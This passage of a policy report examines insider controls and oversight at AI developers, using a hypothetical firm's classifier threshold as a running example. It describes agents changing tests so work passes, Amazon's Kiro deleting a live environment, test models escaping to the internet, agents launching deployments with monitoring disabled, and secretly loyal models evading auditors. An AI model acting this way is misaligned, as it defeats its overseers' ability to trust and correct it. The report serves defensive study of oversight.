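Pellworth could make the record more useful by having Owen state what he did, for example, "I ran the new threshold on 50 requests of my own and read the answers." Somebody can check that claim later, and it makes Owen responsible for a particular task, so he can't assume that another reviewer has done it. If he hadn't done the work, he would also find it harder to sign that statement than to click a button.

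## What do AI developers say they do, and has anyone checked?

In July 2023 Anthropic recommended a design it called multi-party authorisation, in which nobody has standing access to a company's most critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted AI companies to apply the design to every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy an advanced model, and thought even young companies could manage it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had been cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold its weights or customer data. So until at least spring 2026, some accounts at Anthropic still had the kind of access it had advised against.

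Outsiders can make this comparison only because Anthropic published both statements, and a company that published neither would look better. Readers also have to distinguish between what a company promises, what it reports having done, and what outsiders have tested.

### Rules against theft

Most published rules for staff protect the weights from thieves. The usual yardstick is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers a company can probably stop:

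| RAND level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

The focus on theft is understandable, because a company can't get stolen weights back. But Ruth can lower Pellworth's threshold to 0.60 without accessing the weights. A company could reach level 5 on RAND's scale and still let one engineer loosen a classifier.

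The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* covers more than theft. It recommends least privilege, two-person control and programmes to detect insider threats. It advises companies to keep accurate records of each employee's permissions, log what staff do, look for unusual behaviour and train employees to notice it in one another. The Forum based this advice on its members' publications and on talks with their security experts. It did not report which members follow the advice, and it added that the advice may not suit every firm.

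In a later report, the Frontier Model Forum explained how companies build and test safeguards such as classifiers and user monitoring, but deliberately left out organisational security and risk governance. The earlier document gives general advice about privileged access and the later one gives advice about classifiers, but neither covers which employees may loosen a classifier.

A safety case could join the two. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore the idea, which comes from other industries. If Pellworth argued that its classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests, a good safety case would also have to show that no single employee could change the threshold after the test.

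### Anthropic's two-party control

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's report on the protections describes more than 100 new security controls, including one close to the 2023 design. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. In April 2026 Anthropic said the rule also covered other sensitive resources.

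The 2025 report also describes limits on changing code. In the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic required extra reviews of some changes, had engineers sign their edits cryptographically, and gave named teams ownership of critical files. Pellworth needs the same arrangement for its classifier's folder. But Anthropic presented these measures as a defence against attackers who get in through software the company relies on, and it didn't say whether they cover classifiers, reward definitions or safety tests.

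In October 2024 Anthropic published a broader plan, which it called non-binding. It included mandatory review of all production code and security team review of every infrastructure change. The 2025 wording, "additional reviews on some changes", sounds narrower, but these reviews may come on top of a mandatory first one. Outsiders can't tell from the two documents whether the plan was narrowed.

The ASL-3 standard also leaves out some of the people who matter most. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those with no access to systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Any researcher who can request access counts as sophisticated, regardless of training, so the standard excludes everyone entitled to use the two-party control. Anthropic had settled this wording in the same month,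 when it amended a footnote that had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The control is still useful against a stolen account or a dishonest researcher acting alone. The exclusion means Anthropic doesn't claim its defences would hold against a researcher who tried hard to get past them, for instance by giving the approver a plausible reason. In April 2026 it said that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far. RAND puts insiders at level 3, so Anthropic's ASL-3 is weaker on this point than RAND's level 3.

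Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. This shows that bypasses existed in 2025, but Anthropic did not say how many.

### Anthropic's changes in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also reduced standing access and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

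Anthropic also reported that it now automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge. A program can check every change, including one-digit edits that tired reviewers miss. But Anthropic didn't say whether the program can block a merge or whether a person must also approve the change.

In August Anthropic was building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". To prevent accidents, a company can make the protected version the default and warn anyone who switches away from it. An employee who deliberately chooses the weaker version can click through the warning, so stopping her requires a second person's approval or a permission she doesn't have.

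By then Anthropic had put a stronger limit on its tests. A classifier watches for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It should work even if somebody has connected the test machine to the internet by mistake.

According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap as of October 2026, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Under Anthropic's policy, these public goals are not hard commitments. The company has already moved one security deadline from May to September 2026 so that people could work on the July 2027 goal.

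The September project produced a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This is relevant to tampering as well as theft, because the check could reveal that somebody had swapped the approved model for an altered copy. While building the prototype, Anthropic began to sign all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault.

Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it promises to do itself. For companies whose models can automate AI research, the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 and a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access couldn't do much more to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that cover the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. Its own plan for that stage relies mainly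 on keeping and analysing records, which can reveal what an insider did but may not prevent it.

### An exemption that also switched off the logs

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, revealed the size of a gap in its safeguards that had gone unnoticed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and it uses the ratings in training. The classifiers it introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time.

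The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody at Anthropic could find the conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic said many of them had no screening that could have stopped even a less sophisticated would-be weapons maker. The company required two people to approve access to the model's weights, but this setting let tens of thousands of outsiders use the model without the classifier.

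Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts but less so about any the model missed, because the article mentions no human check on a sample of the unflagged ones.

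A separate fault on the same platforms let a few contractors obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no biological classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and blocked this access within hours.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, while the flag was still in use, and did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The discovery also led the company to think it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, and a developer that has never looked has just as much reason to think so. Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly to encourage other companies to check for the same gaps,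 but The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable.

Any company could run a simple test for this kind of failure by sending the same dangerous request through every route to the model, including the contractors' platform, the internal tools and the test systems, and recording which routes return an answer. It would also check that each answer left a log entry.

### OpenAI's action plan

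OpenAI said in a June 2024 post about the security of its research systems that employees need approval from more than one person to reach storage that holds model weights, and that the permission expires. The action plan in OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in is mostly about the agents that escaped.

Most parts of the plan list their measures under "Changes made", but many of those measures were unfinished. OpenAI reported that it had already barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, and that these tests must run on isolated virtual machines. It had also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. But it was still installing sensors on individual machines, tightening the list of places its research systems may connect to, and building a tool to stop every test of a given type at once. It had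 not yet specified in detail which teams must respond when a model misbehaves.

Staff appear in the plan mainly as the people who answer alerts. Some research work may fetch live pages from the internet "on a case-by-case basis", but OpenAI doesn't say who decides each case, whether a second person must agree, or whether the permission expires. The plan includes controls to stop a hijacked program from changing the limits on its own network access. An engineer with the right login can presumably still change those limits, and the plan has no rule for when she may.

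The same gap exists for safeguards that OpenAI removes on purpose. It runs hacking tests without its usual classifiers to measure everything the model can do, and it acknowledges that research work often lacks the protections its customers' products have. The decision to run an unprotected model is therefore sensitive, like Ruth's decision to lower a threshold. OpenAI's response is to isolate the model more strictly. This is sensible, but the person who sets up the test also sets up part of that isolation.

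OpenAI said its repairs had been subject to review by its Safety Advisory Group, a group of its own safety leaders that makes recommendations to the company's management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both bodies can scrutinize the company's work, but neither is outside OpenAI.

### How the companies compare

The table gives the most specific public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

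| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Staff with temporary permission; fewer accounts with standing access than before April 2026 | Staff with temporary permission (2024 post) |
| Must two people approve? | Yes, for weights and other sensitive resources | Yes, for weights (2024 post) |
| Does safety code have separate owners? | Named teams own critical files in repositories for weights and security; unclear for classifiers and tests | No information in the August 2026 plan |
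| Can staff run models without safeguards? | Yes, for tests; controls against doing it by accident were unfinished in August 2026 | Yes, for tests of hacking ability |
| Are exceptions logged? | Not always; one exemption switched off logging until April 2026 | No information in the August 2026 plan |
| Has an outsider checked? | Auditors, on security in general; METR, on part of a risk report | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, on the July break-in |

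Anthropic's column contains more failures partly because Anthropic has disclosed more.

The other large developers have described their controls in more general terms, and again mostly as protection for weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) pairs dangerous abilities with recommended RAND security levels. Meta said in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it would give only a core research team access to a high-risk model. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) proposes restricting access to the weights of the most capable models to core researchers and safety and security teams. xAI said in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) that its security was good enough to stop motivated thieves without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Companies revise such documents often, and newer versions may be more specific.

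Google's description of the launch check on Borg is the most detailed published account of limits on changing code. But Google uses other, undisclosed controls for machine learning code under development, where much of a model's behaviour takes shape. xAI promised to limit changes to its chatbot's prompt, which addressed the right problem, but it gave outsiders no way to confirm that the limit works.

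### Who has checked?

Outside auditors have examined Anthropic's security. The company holds certificates under several general standards, some of which require audits, and it said in 2025 that auditors had suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design. It published neither the suggestions nor the audit reports. These certificates show that a company has a working security programme, but an auditor can grant one without checking whether an engineer acting alone could loosen a bioweapons classifier.

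METR (2026) reviewed only the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise that section along lines the two had discussed, which suggests that outside review can change what a company publishes. The missing classifiers belonged to a different part of the report, so METR could not be expected to find them. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This tested a working control, but one that monitors employees only indirectly, through the agents.

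Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. According to The Next Web, it had not done so by August. For the August report, Anthropic instead gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left anything out. The model took 24 minutes and judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account of one incident instead of removing it entirely. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but the company had built the reviewer and chosen what to show it.

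Anthropic's policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year. By its terms, the review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether those procedures made anything safer. Lawmakers can ask about safety itself but can't easily compel an answer. In its September letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of the risk before its models broke into other organisations' systems.

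For OpenAI, the closest thing to verification was CrowdStrike's work on what happened in July. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of the controls OpenAI has added since.

Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would see more internal information than outside reviewers usually do. An evaluator with an ordinary engineer's account could try to lower a threshold, run a model without its classifiers, switch off a log and skip a safety test, then report which attempts succeeded and how long the staff took to notice. The company would need to know that a test might come, but not when. The evaluator could share the methods only with the company and a regulator, since publishing them would help attackers, and publish just the number of attempts and successes. No developer has published even that much about the limits on its own staff.

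## What happens when AI agents write and review the code?

The limits on Ruth and Owen are meant for changes that one person writes and another reads. Many engineers now have the code written by an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by opening and editing files and running tests. Agents also review code and watch other agents for misbehaviour.

### Rules written for people

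Suppose Ruth tells an agent to stop the classifier refusing chemistry teachers, then goes to lunch. If the agent runs under her login, it can do anything she can. It can push edits to the project, request access to the live system and, if Pellworth never cancelled her old login, set the threshold to 0.60 from the control panel. Pellworth gave Ruth those permissions expecting her to use few of them and to know which would alarm her colleagues. An agent can try dozens of actions while she is away, and the audit log records them all under Ruth's name.

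Giving the agent its own account fixes the log but can break the two-person rule. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own proposals, but if the agent is the author, Ruth can approve the change she asked for without a second person agreeing to it. Pellworth should therefore count whoever gave the agent its task as an author too.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most of the American government's insider-risk rules define an insider as a person, so they may also fail to cover an AI system with the same access. Their memo, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, is about government agencies, but AI developers could use its recommendations. These include testing a system adversarially before giving it access, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour would end that access.

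### Copies that review copies

Agents can also write more code than people have time to read. If Pellworth's engineers used them to propose 100,000 changes a year instead of 10,000, reviewing each change for half an hour would take about 30 people working full time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic. The obvious remedy is to have another agent review the code.

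If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, the two may share faults. Suppose an agent writes 200 harmful changes. In 150 it made a slip, such as editing the wrong line, and in the other 50 it misread what a classifier score means. A copy that catches 90% of the slips but repeats every misreading lets 65 harmful changes through. Adding a second copy reduces that only to about 52. A reviewer that did not share the misreadings and caught 90% of all the harmful changes would let 20 through.

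These figures are invented, and the most important is the share of missed faults that the two copies have in common. Pellworth could estimate it by planting faults and comparing which ones each reviewer misses. A model from another company would probably miss fewer of the same faults, though developers train their models on much of the same text.

An AI reviewer is still worth adding. It doesn't tire, it can read every change, and Pellworth can withhold Ruth's explanation from it. The maintainers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, are trying out such tools for a quick check before a person looks. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* reports that feedback on one of them was positive overall, after some tuning.

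### How much do people still read?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report Apollo published in November, gathers what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed. A transcript here means the record of one agent's session.

| Figure | Who reports it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged, as of November 2026 | Anthropic, when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 | How much of that code a person read first, and how much of it was safety-relevant |
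| Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week | Anthropic | Agents outside its most-used internal platform |
| People read about 50 transcripts a week | Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report | Ordinary code review, and how often the readers miss something |
| Between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions reach human review | Apollo, calculating from OpenAI's March 2026 figures | Settings that OpenAI doesn't monitor |

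In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80%. Neither figure shows that Claude works unsupervised, because an engineer may have specified, read and corrected the code before merging it. The amount of code is also a poor measure of risk, since Ruth's edit to the threshold is one digit long.

Apollo combined the two transcript figures, which come from separate Anthropic publications. Together they imply that people read about 1 in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports roughly thirty summaries a week, so the count varies with the source.

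The 50 flags that people read may be the ones that matter most, because software first removes likely false alarms and summarises what remains. But if 100 of the week's 100,000 flags were serious, people who read only 50 would miss at least half of the serious ones, however good the filtering was. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps. They found no published test of the human reviewers, at Anthropic or elsewhere, although Apollo has itself tested automated monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

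According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed the August Risk Report, Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover all of its use of agents, and it has weaknesses that Anthropic describes only in an unredacted version of the report. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details private, but outsiders then can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

People can also respond too slowly to a problem that monitoring catches. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If OpenAI rated the alert as severe, it missed the 30-minute target in its August plan by about two hours. If an incident set off 5,000 flags, reviewers who together read 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them, though the company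 would presumably bring in more people.

Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make the important go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. They cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a 2024 OpenAI post. Both documents describe who should decide, which is weaker evidence than a record of who did. Even a person who formally decides may be following an agent's advice. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2026, each person's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

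Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Outside assessors have only somewhat better evidence. Redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from METR's November assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research.

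### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let its AI coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" and that customers lost a service for 13 hours.

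Amazon called the disruption extremely limited, saying it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It blamed an engineer whose role had wider permissions than expected. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company described AI's involvement as a "coincidence" and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also denied the Financial Times's claim that a second outage had hit AWS. A senior AWS employee had told the newspaper that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

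The two accounts conflict less than Amazon suggests. By Amazon's own explanation, a person had too much access and the agent inherited it, which is the risk Ruth runs when she leaves an agent working under her login. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to repair it. Kiro's request for authorisation doesn't help much, because it goes to the engineer who started the task and not to a second person.

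Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reported that the AI tools had previously had the same permissions as human operators, without peer review. The new rule addresses the right problem, but The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say whether the rule covers an agent's access as well as an engineer's, or who counts as a peer. The rule protects much less if another agent can be the peer.

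Disagreement about AI's role continued into March 2026, after more outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. It also cited CNBC's report that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused that one. Outsiders can't settle this without the incident records.

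### Agents that change the tests

If Ruth tells an agent to make all the tests pass, the agent can fix the code or change the tests. It might lower a test's pass mark from 990 to 900, or set the test to be skipped. It could do this without ill intent, because Ruth specified only the result.

Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty training environments produced a model that would tamper with its own scoring. The experiment shows how training can cause tampering, but not how often agents tamper in everyday work. Pellworth can measure how often its own agents cheat by giving them tasks that no honest change can complete, such as passing a test that contradicts the written specification. An agent should report that the task is impossible. Any agent that passes has cheated, and Pellworth can compare the rate of cheating across models and instructions.

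Simple permissions prevent the crudest cases. While an agent is repairing the classifier, Pellworth can let it run the safety tests but not edit them. If the agent concludes that a test is wrong, it can submit a separate proposal to the safety team, as Ruth would have to.

### Who answers for an agent's change?

Kubernetes policy makes human contributors fully responsible for every change they submit, whatever tools they used. Contributors must disclose AI help and answer reviewers' questions themselves, and maintainers close a proposal if its author can't explain it. Under a rule like that, if Ruth submits a proposal in which her agent lowered the pass mark, she is as responsible for disabling a safety test as if she had typed 900 herself. If Owen approves it, he is answerable for the checks he said he made.

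Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban*, studied how 67 open-source projects and communities handle AI-generated contributions. They started from the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, found 37 with explicit rules on AI, and followed links from those to 30 more. Two of the researchers coded each set of rules independently, using the versions in force in February 2026. They sorted the 67 by their main approach:

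- Forty accept AI-assisted work on conditions, such as disclosure, proof of testing and a human who takes responsibility. CloudNativePG, a database project, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.
- Fourteen refuse some or all AI-generated work, often because nobody can be sure who owns the copyright. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes such code to be "tainted".
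- Thirteen apply their ordinary quality rules to everything. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, say that contributors have the same obligations whether or not they used AI.

Yang and colleagues chose projects that already had rules, so their figures don't show how common such rules are. The reasons maintainers gave are more informative. They complained mainly that AI makes changes easier to write but no easier to review. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, described submitted work that looked neat but "did nothing it said it did".

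Making a person answerable for code gives them a reason to read it and gives maintainers somebody to question, but the person may still lack the time or knowledge to spot a mistake. If Ruth's agent hands her a thousand changed lines, she may sincerely take responsibility for them and still miss an important one. Pellworth could help by listing any changes to tests, thresholds and permissions separately at the top of each proposal.

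### How oversight can fail with every safeguard working

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for problems of this kind across a whole company. Two of the four researchers work at the University of Oxford and at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and the other two are independent. They used public documents to construct a generic AI developer whose staff use coding agents. They assumed that it already had sensible safeguards, including human code review, monitoring and restricted access. Then they applied three methods that engineers developed for safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

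- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis checks a plan for missing parts, such as a duty that belongs to nobody. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents name no one to keep access rules up to date, assess catastrophic risk, report incidents, or pause and restrict a model. They name a role that can expand a model's use but none that can cut it back.
- System-Theoretic Process Analysis lists the commands that each person or program can give and asks when each would be dangerous. An order to stop an agent, for example, can come after the harm, because approval took too long or the warning sat in a queue. OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in September fits this description.
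- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method asks how ordinary variation in daily work could add up to a failure, even if everything works as designed.

A company may have assigned someone a duty that its public documents don't mention. But OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is evidence of one of the gaps, because the company acknowledged there that it still had to clarify who could pause work and approve resuming it.

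The resonance method produced the findings most relevant to Pellworth. Owen decides whether to merge a change based on Ruth's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's warning. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their coding agents after each session ends, so the warning may arrive after Owen has approved the change. Owen gets the agent's explanation with the code, so he may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of asking what the code does, and giving him more time wouldn't solve that.

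Safeguards can also weaken together. Pellworth grants a few more exceptions, deletes alerts that have never caught anything, and keeps the same number of reviewers while proposals multiply. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the chance of catching a fault. A new model can also cause a sudden gap in monitoring, because staff tuned the monitoring to the old model.

The problem that takes longest to develop concerns the tests. Suppose an agent wrongly treats certain questions about fertiliser as harmless, and it writes both the classifier's code and the tests for it. The tests then contain the same error, so they can't catch it, even though no agent has cheated. Later agents read both the code and the tests as examples of correct work and repeat the error. This is a good reason for people on the safety team to write the 1,000 dangerous requests, or at least to check them independently.

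Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. Public documents describe how work ought to happen, and only the companies have records of how it does happen. The resonance method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. The researchers used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios, and they didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. Two of their findings are still plausible because they resemble known human failures: the Sydney nurses who gave their colleagues the details before a check, and the drift that Vaughan described at NASA.

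They want companies to regularly give an auditor figures such as how many exceptions exist, how old they are, and how many proposals each reviewer handles. The public would see only summaries, because the full figures could help an attacker.

### Limits for agents

Pellworth can mostly adapt its existing rules, starting by giving each agent its own identity and recording it alongside the name of the person who set the task. Kubernetes instead forbids contributors from listing an AI as co-author, so that responsibility stays with a human, and relies on them to mention AI help in the proposal. That suits volunteers who work on their own computers, but a company that controls its agents' accounts can record both names, so investigators can see what the agent did and whom to ask about it.

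The agent's permissions should be narrower than Ruth's. To investigate refusals, it needs to read the classifier's records and propose edits. It should lose that access when the task ends. It doesn't need access to the control panel or the weights, or the right to approve anything. If it starts other agents, they should get no more access than it has. Under these limits, the AWS agent could have recommended deleting the environment but couldn't have deleted it.

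Some decisions should stay with people no matter how capable the agents become. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of these decisions, and one of their candidates is the decision to weaken oversight of agents. They note that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not yet said which.

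The main objection to keeping people involved is that they slow everything down. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a company whose rivals remove the people will feel pressure to do the same. Asking for approval too often also makes each approval less reliable. If Pellworth's agents did 500 tasks a day and asked permission ten times in each, and each answer took 30 seconds, people would spend about 42 hours a day answering and would soon stop reading the requests. If agents needed approval only to loosen a safeguard, and this happened ten times a day, Pellworth could spend 15 minutes on each request, or two and a half hours in total. Agents could still tighten a safeguard without approval, for instance by raising the threshold so that the classifier refuses more requests.

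This depends on recognising which requests loosen a safeguard, and the hard cases will look more like xAI's July 2025 update than Ruth's threshold. An automated reviewer can flag likely cases but will miss some, so Pellworth should also test the whole assistant's behaviour after each release.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the human approvers too, by planting flaws like those Pellworth could use to test Owen. American airport security similarly tests staff who X-ray bags by adding fake images of weapons to their screens. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they normally perform. Pellworth should plant the flaws throughout the year, and some should come with a well-written explanation of why the change is safe.

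## Who can hold executives to the same limits?

Pellworth's limits stop Ruth from lowering the threshold to 0.60 on her own, but they don't stop the chief executive. Without editing the file himself, he can replace the safety engineer who objects, tell the administrators to drop the rule requiring the safety team's approval, or declare this launch an exception and order everyone to carry on. All of these are ordinary uses of his authority, and the audit log might show only a change with the required approvals.

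Two-person approval works only if the second person is free to refuse. Suppose the chief executive holds one key in a 2-of-5 scheme, and each of the other four keyholders has a 10% chance of giving in to him. If those chances are independent, he gets a second key about 34% of the time. If the approval has to come from one particular safety officer, he gets it 10% of the time. Adding keyholders would raise his chances. The 10% figure is probably too low for people whose pay he sets. He needs no second approval to take the assistant offline, which any employee may do alone.

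### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review new models before public release. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed the test in Roose (2024), *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, in the New York Times. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft never got the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

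Microsoft's spokesman at first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the joint board's approval. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its own account. In *The Optimist*, a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Hagey (2025) reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a long board meeting at which the company's leaders hadn't mentioned it.

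No public account seems to name the person at Microsoft who decided to launch without the joint board's approval. An executive may have overruled the board, or a team may have skipped it. Either way, the approval requirement was only a written rule, because Microsoft ran the servers and could launch without approval. OpenAI could have enforced the rule by withholding the model until the board approved the launch, though that would have meant confronting its largest investor.

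### Could a few insiders misuse advanced AI?

Executives who override limits usually do so to rush a launch. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much worse case, in which a leader uses AI to seize power. It argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, a leader no longer has to persuade anyone.

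Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a coup using AI could happen. A leader could openly build an AI workforce that obeys only him. Somebody could hide a loyalty in AI systems that governments and armies then adopt. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to themselves. The head of a leading AI company would be well placed to try any of these. They recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, strong security, and sharing powerful abilities among several institutions.

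*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, discusses secretly loyal models, which advance the interests of a particular person or organisation without their operators, auditors or users knowing. The beneficiary could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that an AI model could favour a particular person or organisation. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. In an experiment summarised in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained openly available models to favour a particular party under narrow conditions. Auditors who could test the models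 only from outside failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Direct questioning never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

But nobody has shown that a company deliberately put such a loyalty into a model it released, and the experiment covered only narrow loyalties. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a model that looks for its own opportunities to help someone it is secretly loyal to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a catastrophe would require a model to learn the intended loyalty, hide it, and be capable enough and widely enough used to act on it. The post treats hiding the loyalty as the least certain of these. It also ranks company leaders among the most worrying potential culprits, because they can reach the training systems and get around security and monitoring.

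The post nevertheless argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than models that go wrong by themselves. Someone has to benefit, so auditors can list perhaps 25 likely beneficiaries and test for loyalty to each. Someone also has to give the instructions, probably by typing them to an automated researcher, so a company can monitor what its people type. Investigators who find out who planted a loyalty can keep that person from trying again. And a model from another company probably won't have the same loyalty, so each can check the other's work.

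Most of these defences are weaker against a chief executive than against a rogue engineer. Monitoring what people type works only if he can't switch off the log, and at Anthropic one internal setting switched off both the safeguards and the logging for months. Comparing companies works only while several are about equally advanced, and according to the post itself, one will more likely than not pull ahead. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends that companies strictly limit access to their training systems, "including for executives".

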